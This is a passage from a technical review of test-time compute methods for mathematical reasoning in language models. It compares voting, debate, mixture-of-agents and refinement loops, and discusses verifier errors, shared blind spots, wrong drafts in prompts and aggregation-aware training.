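On MATH500, voting beat every form of debate for all of these models except GPT-4o-mini. On AIME, the best form of debate beat voting for the three smallest models and lost to it for the other three. Yang and colleagues conclude that debate helps most when problems are very hard and models are weak. They write that debate doubled the 3B model's AIME accuracy, but their table shows a rise from 8.9% to 11.1%. The 1.5B model's accuracy did double, from 2.2% to 4.4%.

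The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Debate's largest lead on AIME is 2.2 points, or about 1.3 problems out of 60, and it comes from the best of three forms of debate. At 10% accuracy, the choice of 60 problems alone gives a standard error of 3.9 points. The deficits for the GPT-4o models are slightly larger, at two problems each, but come from a single run.

Among the three forms of debate, accuracy on MATH500 rose for every model in the table as the number of agents increased and the number of rounds fell. The 1.5B model scored 51.5% with two agents, 52.9% with four and 59.1% with eight. The most accurate form, eight agents with two rounds, is also the one most like a plain vote.

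Producing 16 answers takes a different amount of compute under each method, because the number of earlier solutions the model reads varies. It reads none in voting and 15 in total in self-refinement. In debate, two agents over eight rounds read 28, four agents over four rounds read 48, and eight agents over two rounds read 64. However, a debate stops early if all its agents agree, so it may produce fewer than 16 answers, while voting always uses all 16.

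Debate recovered correct answers that a vote would usually miss. When exactly one of four agents was right at the start, the 3B model's debates ended on the correct answer 64% of the time, close to the 67% that Farmanfarmaian measured when a newer model aggregated four attempts with one correct. At equal budgets, however, voting can choose from 16 first attempts, compared with only four in a four-agent debate, so debate has to recover enough minority answers to make up for starting with fewer attempts.

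Yang and colleagues also mixed Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B in one debate. Accuracy on MATH500 generally moved towards the harmonic mean of the models' separate scores, a little below their ordinary average, and usually ended below Qwen's accuracy alone. The two weaker models rarely solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, so they added few correct answers for it to adopt.

### Mixture-of-agents at equal run time

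Wunderlich and colleagues found results more favorable to collaboration. They tested voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model write solutions, then each copy in the next layer reads them all and writes a new one. A single call in the last layer combines the results. Five copies and four layers take 16 calls, with five in each of the first three layers and one in the last. The procedure closely resembles repeated aggregation, in that every new attempt draws on the whole population.

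They ran 34 configurations of the four methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. They then looked for the Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beats on both accuracy and estimated run time. The largest configurations used about 20 times as much compute as a single attempt.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
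|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 call | 64.3% |
| Majority voting | 10 attempts | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-refinement used more compute than a single attempt but scored lower. Voting stopped improving at about 10 attempts and debate at about four agents, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. Mixture-of-agents did best with one more copy than layers, as with three copies and two layers or four copies and three layers. In debate, adding agents helped more reliably than adding rounds, as Yang and colleagues also found.

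Each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, which is larger than the lead of either debate or mixture-of-agents over voting. But the methods answered the same questions, so the uncertainty in the difference between two methods depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on 150 of the 1,000 questions for voting and mixture-of-agents, their 2.7-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points and would be fairly convincing. If it happened on 400, the standard error would be 2 points and the difference would be less convincing. Picking each method's best configuration on the same questions used to compare them also favors methods with more settings to vary, and voting has only one.

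Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the model solved them in 20 single attempts. With 15 to 20 times the compute of a single attempt, average accuracy across all the methods rose by 2.2 points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. On hard questions, accuracy rose from 8.4% for a single attempt to 13.6% for configurations using one to five times that compute, stayed between 14% and 15% up to 15 times, and reached 17.4% at 15 to 20 times. These averages combine all the methods, so they show that hard questions gain more from compute, but not that they gain more from collaboration.

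### Parallel attempts and successive rethinking

In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang and colleagues compared voting over parallel attempts with a single chain in which the model repeatedly rethinks its previous answer. They used two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and up to 32 generations per problem. The results at 32 generations distinguish between producing a correct answer at some point and giving a correct final answer.

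| Model and test | Single attempt | Chain, last answer | Chain, correct at any point | Parallel, vote | Parallel, any attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 74.2% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 83.6% | 91.8% |
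| 7B, MATH-500 | 82.0% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 86.8% | 92.2% |

On AIME 2024, the smaller model's chain gave a correct answer at some point on 70% of the problems, but its last answer was correct on only 30%, no better than a single attempt. Parallel attempts found correct answers to more problems, and voting kept more of them. However, the chain returned its last answer, while the parallel method voted over all 32. A vote over the chain's answers would separate the effect of rethinking from the effect of the selection rule.

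Single runs on 30 problems are also noisy. On AIME 2025, the 7B model's chain scored 53.3% with 4 generations, 40.0% with 8 and 43.3% with 32. Its vote rose from 53.3% to 60.0%, then fell back to 53.3%. The evidence that parallel attempts are more accurate is strongest for the smaller model, where they solved seven more problems on AIME 2024 and four more on AIME 2025 at 32 generations. With the 7B model on MATH-500, the gap was only 0.4 points.

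Wang and colleagues also tested their formula for the point at which another generation is no longer worthwhile. On MATH-500, its predictions for parallel attempts correlated with the observed points at 0.77 and 0.80. But the researchers estimated each problem's success rate from the same 32 attempts they used to observe its plateau, so the result shows that the formula describes these curves fairly well but is weaker evidence that it can predict a plateau in advance.

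### Equal samples and unequal compute

Two methods can use the same number of initial samples but very different amounts of compute. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) sampled eight attempts at each problem, put each through four cycles of continuation, criticism and correction, and then took a vote, using 104 calls per problem. The baseline was a vote over eight attempts, which used 8 calls. Refinement raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 39.5% to 47.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and from 79.0% to 81.6% on MATH500. Bilal and colleagues note that they fixed the number of samples, not the total compute. Their results therefore don't show whether refinement beats a vote over 104 attempts.

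The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 29.4% to 58.0%. Yang and colleagues reported 60.5% for a model with the same name, using a vote over 16 attempts, twice as many as the 29.4% baseline used. Doubling the votes would not normally double accuracy, so the two studies probably used different model versions, prompts or ways of extracting answers. Some of the gain from refinement may come from correcting the form of the answer rather than the mathematics.

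More calls did not always help within the method either. On a 40-problem set from another American contest, the same model scored 32.5% with five attempts and four cycles (65 calls), and the same with eight attempts and four cycles. With ten attempts and five cycles (160 calls), it scored 27.5%, a drop of two problems.

Hu and colleagues come closest to comparing methods at equal token counts on olympiad problems. On IMO-AnswerBench, their vote over 16 attempts used about 0.90 million tokens and scored 5 points lower than PaCoRe at its medium budget of 1.08 million. Even a vote using 14.5 million tokens scored lower than PaCoRe using 306,000, so the small difference in budgets cannot explain PaCoRe's lead, although its extra training might explain part of it.

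Token counts are misleading when models differ in size, because a larger model uses more operations per token. A common estimate is two operations per active parameter per token. A single attempt by Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, scored 71.7% on IMO-AnswerBench with 34,000 tokens. The 16-attempt vote by the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same, using 27 times as many tokens but only about ten times as many operations. PaCoRe's 306,000-token version used about three times as many operations as Qwen3-235B's single attempt and scored 4 points higher.

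Switching to a larger model can be a better use of compute than adding rounds. In experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, no configuration of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, although some used more compute than a single attempt by the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. The larger model's role also mattered. Mixture-of-agents scored 69.6% when the 70B model wrote the solutions and the 8B model did the final aggregation, and 52.9% with the roles reversed.

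### Why the rankings differ

Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement. On most MATH500 problems, the correct answer is already the most common one among the attempts, so extra rounds improve little on a vote. On harder problems, the correct answer is more often in the minority, so methods that read full solutions can do better than a vote, as PaCoRe does on IMO-AnswerBench. But if no attempt contains a useful idea, neither method helps much. On Apex, a vote over 256 attempts scored 0%, and the version of PaCoRe that used the most compute scored 2.3%.

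A model's strength has two opposite effects on how much refinement improves on voting. A weaker model's correct answers are in the minority on more problems, which leaves more room to improve on a vote, as Yang and colleagues found on AIME. But a weaker model is also worse at recognising a correct solution. At 64 calls on the HLE set, PaCoRe beat voting by only 0.9 points with the 4B model and 2.3 points with the 30B model.

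Mixing models helps only if the weaker ones solve problems that the strongest cannot. Yang and colleagues found few such problems on MATH500. Rance and colleagues found that a mixture of reasoning models produced more correct answers but was also more likely to discard them. The two studies therefore differ partly in whether they count all the correct answers the models produce or only those they return as final answers.

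Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting on MMLU-Pro is harder to explain. It could come from the test's multiple-choice questions, which covered many subjects, from the larger model, or from chance, since the lead is small. How compute was measured doesn't explain it, because the best debate used 8 calls and the best vote used 10.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison between a refinement loop and a simpler method would meet these conditions.

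- All methods use the same model, with the same training, and the same way of extracting answers. If one method needs special training, the baselines are also run on the trained model.
- The budget includes every check, summary, memory update and final selection. Researchers report input tokens, output tokens, calls and waiting time separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.
- The baseline gets the whole budget. If a loop makes 1,500 calls, the comparison includes a vote over 1,500 attempts and a simpler loop with more rounds or greater width.
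- Researchers choose each method's settings for each budget on a separate set of problems. A system designed for twenty rounds may need fewer checks if it has to stop after two.
- Each method returns one answer under a stated selection rule. Average accuracy and pass@N appear beside that score, and a vote over the final attempts shows whether a special selection rule adds anything.
- The methods face the same problems over several complete runs, and researchers publish the results for each problem. Eight attempts within one loop can't replace eight runs, because the attempts influence one another.

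## Why the loops stop improving: studies of checking and shared errors

A comparison at equal compute shows which method reaches higher accuracy, but not why its accuracy levels off. A refinement loop can stall because the verifier fails to detect a wrong solution, or because the solver can't use correct criticism. Both produce the same flat accuracy curve. To tell them apart, researchers have examined verifier scores inside the loops, or changed one part of a loop and measured the effect.

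### Is checking a proof easier than finding one?

Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Refinement loops rely on a similar gap for proofs. A model that rarely writes a correct proof may still be able to spot a false step when it checks a proof line by line. Dang and colleagues connect this intuition to the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

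They argue that the intuition supports only a verdict of correct or incorrect, whereas loops often use the verifier's score to measure progress. Suppose a proof leaves one claim unproved. Filling the gap might take two lines, or it might be as hard as solving the whole problem, and a verifier that can't solve the problem can't distinguish these cases. A good new idea can even lower the score, because it exposes difficulties that the previous attempt didn't reach.

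Even a simple verdict is harder to reach for a proof than for a multiplication, because written proofs leave out steps. To check a phrase such as "the other cases are similar", a grader has to work out the missing argument. This may help explain why the best model correctly classified 54% of the 1,000 graded proofs from Luong and colleagues, where guessing among the four categories would give about 25%.

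A loop needs only a decision to accept or reject each proof, so Dang and colleagues measured errors on the same 1,000 proofs by counting a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. All three graders in the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |
| Strict prompt | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
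| Strict prompt, with three attempts from the loop | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |

The strict prompt matches human marks least well, partly because it gave full marks to only 30 of the 300 perfect proofs. Yet the pipeline worked better with it than with the version that also reads three attempts. A wrongly rejected proof leads to another round, but the search stops once the grader accepts a flawed one. A grader's accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is inside a loop.

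Newer models still have trouble rejecting bad proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 55.8% of invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts'. Across all models, the average rejection rate was 12.3 percentage points higher when only the verdict counted. Models therefore rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reason, which would mislead a solver that acted on it.

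Strict instructions can make even small models catch most errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) achieved this with a set of prompts with different checking strategies, but the prompts also caused models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

### Higher scores for unsolved problems

Wu and colleagues examined the scores that the TMAS verifier gave during the twenty-round runs on 50 hard olympiad problems. They averaged the scores for each problem over all rounds and attempts, then compared the problems that the 4B model solved at least once with those it never solved. The average was higher for the problems it never solved (0.854) than for those it solved at least once (0.744), a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). A useful verifier would give lower scores to the never-solved problems, since every attempt at them has a wrong answer.

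Wu and colleagues attribute this to a limit that the solver and verifier share because they run on the same model. When a problem is beyond the model's ability, the solver writes a plausible but flawed solution, and the verifier can't find the flaw. TMAS then stores doubtful results in its shared notes, and later solvers build on them.

This evidence is only a correlation, since the two groups of problems may differ in other ways. Some problems may lead to short, tidy solutions that are wrong, while others lead to attempts with obvious gaps. Any wrong reference answers in this hard subset would also produce the pattern, because correct solutions would then earn high verifier scores but count as failures.

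The model solved more of the problems after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving practice problems. Verifier scores rose in both groups, and the difference between them shrank to 0.056 and was no longer significant (p = 0.448). The scores still failed to separate the two groups in the right direction, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the verifier became reliable. The groups also contained different problems after training, so the differences before and after training aren't directly comparable.

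The verifier was still useful overall, since TMAS was least accurate when Wu and colleagues removed the checks. The verifier's reports can help on problems the model is able to solve, even if the scores are misleading on the hardest ones.

### How a solver and a verifier miss the same error

A solver and verifier that run on the same model share its knowledge and tendencies. If the solver assumes that a certain kind of tile must stand upright, the verifier may assume it too. Reasoning models also check their work before they answer, so the errors left in a finished solution are more likely to be ones the model doesn't detect.

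Repeated checks don't catch errors that the model never detects. Suppose each check misses an ordinary error 30% of the time, independently of the others. Eight checks will then all miss it less than once in 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of wrong proofs contain only errors that the model never detects, those proofs will pass however many checks are run.

More rounds can make results worse. Suppose that in each round on a hard problem, the solver has a 0.5% chance of writing a correct proof and a 2% chance of writing a wrong one that the checker always accepts. A loop that stops at the first accepted proof has a 40% chance of stopping within 20 rounds and a 92% chance within 100. In both cases, four out of five accepted proofs are wrong, so the extra rounds mostly replace unsolved problems with accepted errors.

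*QED* (2026) describes this problem in early versions of a system for research-level proofs. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, the earlier reasoning made the model more likely to accept it. Using separate calls for writing and checking removed that influence, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws. These observations come from developing the system, not from a controlled measurement.

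*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested for this bias directly. It compared how often models accepted their own wrong proofs and those from other sources, and found no compelling evidence that they favored their own. This result and the earlier one are compatible if many models miss the same errors, because a model would then accept wrong proofs equally often whatever their source. The test also differed from a refinement loop, where the solver has already rewritten the proof to satisfy the verifier.

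*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The study used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the released model, a version fine-tuned on examples of proofs and checks, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Each version judged each of 300 proofs eight times. A panel accepted a proof only if every judgment gave it full marks. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs counted as correct.

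| Panel | Judgments | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and released | 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained | 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

These rates apply to proofs chosen to be difficult, but the panels can still be compared because they judged the same proofs. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding the reinforcement-trained version removed six of them, while adding the same number of judgments from the released model removed only two. A second verifier therefore helps most when it catches errors that the first one misses, though the counts are small and the released model is also generally more lenient.

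One proof received full marks in all 24 judgments, although it rested on a false symmetry argument and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Models from different companies can also miss the same errors. At the 2026 IMO, the system's own verifiers and the outside jury both estimated its score at about 32 points, but the official score was 30. The whole difference came from two problems that the official markers gave only one point each.

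However, a strict verifier can avoid accepting most errors even when the same model wrote the proofs. When the fine-tuned version worked alone, Moshkov and colleagues had it check each proof up to 64 times and accept only those with at least 60 valid judgments, all giving full marks. It accepted proofs for 21 of 30 problems, and the outside jury gave all 21 full marks. Under the same rule, the released model accepted proofs for 23 problems, which earned 145 of 161 points. These results show that the verifier avoided most errors only if the jury didn't miss the same ones.

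### The cognitive plateau and the cognitive well

In February 2026, Dang and colleagues named two ways a loop can get stuck. In a "cognitive plateau", the solver has a partial solution but is far from a complete one. The verifier keeps finding flaws, the solver can't repair them all, and the score barely changes. In a "cognitive well", refinement settles on a wrong proof that the verifier accepts or judges almost correct.

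Refinement can stall even in formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step and a verifier's blind spot can't be the cause. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and refined each in five separate runs of up to 32 iterations. Some of the wrong proofs usually led to a correct one within a few iterations. Even from the same starting proof, some runs quickly succeeded while others drifted away and failed. The result covers only one theorem, but it shows that the starting proof and chance can decide whether correct feedback leads to a repair.

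Dang and colleagues suggest that a cognitive well develops because the solver keeps rewriting the proof to answer the verifier's objections. Suppose the verifier flags step 4 as unjustified. The solver may add a convincing but false argument, and if the verifier misses the error, it drops the objection. After several such rounds, the proof may pass the verifier's check without being any closer to correct.

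Their main example is the pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, which accepts a solution once it passes five checks in a row. When Luong and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 Advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, its internal verifier gave full marks to its solutions to 28 of them. Human experts gave the pipeline about 52 of the 210 points, so at most seven of the 28 solutions could have been fully correct.

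The pipeline's search rule makes accepted errors more likely, because the pipeline makes up to 100 runs per problem and stops when one produces an accepted solution. If a single run has a 2% chance of ending on an accepted wrong proof, 100 runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

A loophole in the verifier's instructions also contributed. In their own run of the pipeline, Dang and colleagues found an accepted solution that was explicitly described in its own text as incomplete. The problem asked for all functions that satisfy an equation. The solution contained claimed proofs of two partial results but did not rule out the remaining functions. The verifier apparently checked whether the partial results were true, not whether they answered the question.

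Dang and colleagues tested this by running the verifier 20 times on the full text and 20 times without the passage admitting the gap. It accepted the full text 6 times and the shortened text never, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. So the wording of a solution can affect the verdict even when the mathematics stays the same. At a 30% pass rate, five passes in a row happen about once in 400 sequences, but the pipeline gets many opportunities over its 100 runs. The loophole explains this one solution, but they do not show how many of the other accepted errors came from it.

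### Testing doubtful claims in a fresh context

To escape a plateau or well, Dang and colleagues take the doubtful claims out of a proof and test them separately.

1. Four solvers write proofs, and a strict verifier lists the gaps in each one. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in three separate checks.
2. If no proof passes, the model reads the most promising attempts and identifies up to three claims on which they depend but which remain in doubt. It writes each claim, and the negation of each claim, as a self-contained problem.
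3. Fresh solvers try to prove the claim, while others try to prove its negation. None of them see the original proof.
4. If the verifier accepts a proof of only one of the two, the proven statement goes into a shared memory. If it accepts both or neither, the claim remains unresolved.
5. Three solvers return to the original problem with the shared memory. A fourth starts again from the problem alone, so that not every attempt follows the same ideas.

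Steps 2 to 5 can repeat up to three times. In one geometry problem, the model identified the claim that points L, U and V lie on a straight line. A fresh solver proved it with Menelaus's theorem, which gives a condition for three points on the sides of a triangle, or their extensions, to be in line. Several lines in the problem then turned out to be the same line, which made the rest of the proof much simpler.

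Trying to prove a claim's negation protects against false claims. Suppose that a claim is false, that the verifier accepts a faulty proof of it 20% of the time, and that a solver proves the negation 60% of the time. Testing only the claim would add an error to the memory in 20% of cases. If the two outcomes are independent, testing both reduces this to 8%. In another 48% of cases, it adds a proof that the claim is false to the memory, so the solvers can abandon that approach.

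Dang and colleagues first tested the extraction stage by removing it and rerunning 12 problems that the Gemini 2.5 Pro version had solved with full marks, allowing the remaining loop the same number of tokens. Six of the 12 solutions ended below full marks, five of them with a score of 0 or 1. On one problem, the internal verifier gave 6 out of 7 to a completely wrong solution, and the loop stayed with that solution. But the test included only problems that the full system had already solved, so some would probably have failed in a rerun with the extraction stage in place as well.

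A later test avoids this selection by using all 30 Advanced problems. Without the extraction stage, the loop scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full pipeline. The loop could use up to about 2.1 million tokens per problem, the most the full pipeline used on any problem. Ten runs with Gemini 3 Flash suggest that scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points from run to run. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores vary by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 21 points.

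This is strong evidence that the extraction stage helps for a reason other than extra compute. It doesn't show which part of the stage is responsible, because the test removed the extracted claims, the fresh contexts and the memory of proven results together. Better solver instructions explain little of the gain. On the 30 Basic problems, this pipeline's solver prompt averaged 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for Huang and Yang's.

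### Wrong drafts in the prompt

Fresh contexts could help because wrong drafts influence later attempts. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Drag* by giving models the same problems with and without incorrect solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check each draft before writing a new solution. The problems were ones that a group of open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows accuracy with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts.

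| Model | AIME 2025 (13 problems) | HMMT 2025 (21 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2%, 90.4%, 92.3% | 99.4%, 99.4%, 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5%, 81.7%, 82.7% | 91.1%, 84.8%, 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8%, 55.3%, 40.4% | 61.0%, 48.5%, 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9%, 18.8%, 20.7% | 58.6%, 20.5%, 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7%, 20.2%, 11.1% | 42.3%, 34.2%, 32.7% |

Across eight tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. Stronger models generally lost less, and some of their changes in accuracy are too small to interpret on so few problems. Because the researchers added the drafts themselves, the larger drops are evidence that the drafts lowered accuracy.

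Cheng and colleagues found that after reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch, even when the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect. They tested this with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured closeness by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another.

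On responses where the models themselves detected the error and rejected the draft, two Nemotron models recovered much, and sometimes more than all, of the accuracy they had lost, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers selected those responses afterwards and a model may detect errors more often on problems it finds easier.

GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy gradually declined under repeated refinement, while the accuracy of majority voting over separate attempts improved. Researchers reported a similar decline in 2023 for models without a reasoning phase, and some concluded that language models could not correct their own reasoning. Newer models do gain from refinement, so that conclusion no longer holds in general. Correct drafts usually help, so whether a loop improves accuracy depends on the mix of correct and incorrect drafts and on how the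 model uses them.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm from wrong drafts. In one method, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used it to filter out bad steps. With one wrong draft on HMMT 2025, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 20.5% to 45.8%, still below its 58.6% without a draft. Nemotron-32B reached 92.0%, above its original 80.4%. In another, they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after rejecting a draft. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

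### Less variety and longer prompts

The earlier experiments with RSA and PaCoRe showed that attempts become more alike as a loop continues. This doesn't prove that loss of variety causes a plateau, because attempts also become alike when they all reach the correct answer. A better test is to add variety and see whether accuracy keeps improving.

In the first round of Moshkov and colleagues' olympiad system, the reinforcement-trained model made 128 attempts per problem, and the top-ranked proofs earned 135 of 210 points. Doubling the attempts raised the score only to 139. Adding 64 attempts from the fine-tuned model instead raised it to 159, using about as many tokens as the doubling. Adding 128 attempts from the released model raised it only to 140.

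The fine-tuned model helped because it solved different problems. The verifier accepted proofs for 18 problems after 128 attempts from each of the two trained models. Seven had accepted proofs only from the reinforcement-trained model, and five only from the fine-tuned one. Doubling the reinforcement-trained model's attempts solved only one of those five. More attempts from the same model therefore do little for problems outside its usual range.

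When Wu and colleagues raised the share of exploratory attempts in TMAS above a fifth, the system tried more distinct strategies but finished with lower accuracy. If every attempt explores, none builds on the partial results already found.

Longer prompts may also limit a loop, but the evidence is less clear. On difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 57.6% without a draft to 34.2% with one wrong draft and 23.3% with two. The second draft made the prompt longer, but it also added more wrong reasoning. Farmanfarmaian's test with solutions to unrelated problems separated these two effects better, but the content of those solutions could still distract the model, so length alone may not be the cause.

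### Correct solutions that the loop rejects or rewrites

Strict checking reduces accepted errors but also sends correct solutions back for revision. The panel that Moshkov and colleagues used at the IMO rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs in their difficult test set. Allowing two of its 16 judgments to fall short of full marks reduced this to 59.4% but raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from 1.1% to 17.0%. In this set, the looser rule accepted about one additional wrong proof for each additional correct one.

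A loop that keeps only its latest solution may replace a correct proof while trying to repair a flaw that doesn't exist. Without the claim-extraction stage, solutions in the pipeline by Dang and colleagues repeatedly gained and lost points during a run. Some of these changes may be noise from the automatic grader, so they aren't an exact measure of harmful revisions.

Keeping earlier proofs limits the damage. Moshkov and colleagues store every proof with its scores and submit the highest-ranked one if none passes the panel. When the reinforcement-trained model worked alone for eight rounds, its accepted proofs earned 152 points on 23 problems. Submitting the best rejected proof for each of the other seven added 28 points, so the verifier had rejected proofs that contained much useful work.

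Another option is to replace the current solution only when a revision looks better. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* compares the two on progress, severity of errors and overall strategy. In formal mathematics, the proof checker still decides when the search has succeeded. For written olympiad proofs, a model must judge both whether a revision is better and whether a proof is correct, and it can discard a useful solution too early. Moshkov and colleagues found that aggressive filtering sometimes removed attempts that would later have led to correct proofs.

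## Training models to use additional rounds

Most of the loops described so far use models trained to answer a problem in a single attempt. Refinement needs other skills, such as judging a draft, repairing an error or choosing between conflicting solutions. Training models in these skills might raise accuracy in round 0, bring it to its plateau in fewer rounds, or raise the plateau.

The two earlier accounts of a ceiling differ on whether better first attempts raise it. In the two-rate model, the ceiling depends only on how often a round repairs wrong answers and spoils correct ones, so a lead in round 0 shrinks with every round. In the pass@N account, better first attempts include a correct solution to more problems, which raises the ceiling. A lead that grows over the rounds is therefore evidence that training did more than raise the starting score, but it doesn't prove that the model became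 better at refining.

### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. In mathematics, the reward can come from comparing the final answer with a known one. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.7 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

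During this training, the prompt contains only the problem. In a later round of a loop, it also contains several long solutions, some of them wrong, and the model was never rewarded for comparing them. Training can also make attempts more alike by reinforcing the approach that already works most often, so there is less to combine during aggregation. Hu and colleagues use the term "reasoning solipsism" for another failure, in which a model ignores the attempts in its prompt and solves the problem from scratch.

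### Adding earlier attempts to the training prompts

Venkatraman and colleagues tested whether this mismatch harms RSA, their method of repeated aggregation. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 300 steps on 16,000 mathematics problems and about 12,000 puzzles. For one copy, each prompt contained only the problem or puzzle. For the other, half of the prompts also contained four solutions by the original model, with instructions to combine them. They call this second method aggregation-aware training. Training rewarded both copies for correct solutions.

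They then ran RSA for ten rounds on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, a programming test and two sets of puzzles. The copy trained on problems alone did worse than the untrained model on four of the five tests. The aggregation-aware copy beat the problems-only copy on all five tests and the untrained model on every test except AIME. Its training included only about half as many plain problems, so extra training on solving problems can't explain its lead. It also improved at programming, which was not part of the training.

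The evidence is weaker for contest mathematics. Only two of the five tests are mathematics contests, each with 30 problems, and the model given aggregation-aware training outperformed the untrained model in one of them. The solutions in the training prompts came from the untrained model, so the trained model was never trained on its own attempts or on attempts as similar to one another as those in later rounds.

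*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares several forms of training and reports accuracy after each round, which helps distinguish higher starting accuracy from larger gains over later rounds. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, aggregation made this model less accurate.

| Training | First attempts | Pass@4 of first attempts | After one round | After three rounds |
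|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Single answers | 24.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Aggregation of stored attempts | 19.7% | 27.4% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Both together | 24.9% | 33.2% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Both together, with a group reward (ParaGator) | 26.2% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 34.0% |

The pass@4 averages in the last two rows are recalculated from the scores on the individual tests, because the published table has 33.2% in the wrong row.

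Training can increase how much a model gains from additional rounds even when it does little for the first attempts. Training on single answers raised the starting score by 9.5 points, and three rounds then added 3.2. Training on aggregation raised the starting score by only 4.2 points, but three rounds then added 11.8. The aggregation method comes from *The Majority is not always right* (2025), in which a trained aggregator beat majority voting and also worked when given solutions from stronger models.

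The aggregation-trained model's final accuracy also exceeded the pass@4 of its first attempts. No model in the earlier test of this ceiling did that. But each round had 32 attempts, and a correct answer in any of them could spread to later rounds, so the model may not have solved any problem that all its first attempts got wrong.

ParaGator, the method with the best final score, uses different rewards for the two stages. An aggregated solution earns a reward if it is correct, while a group of first attempts earns one if at least one attempt in it is correct. With eight attempts and groups of four, for example, five correct attempts guarantee that every group contains one, so additional correct attempts earn no further reward. This focuses training on problems where correct attempts are rare. Without the group reward, the same joint training produced a final score 6.5 points lower, as expected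 under the pass@N account given its lower pass@4.

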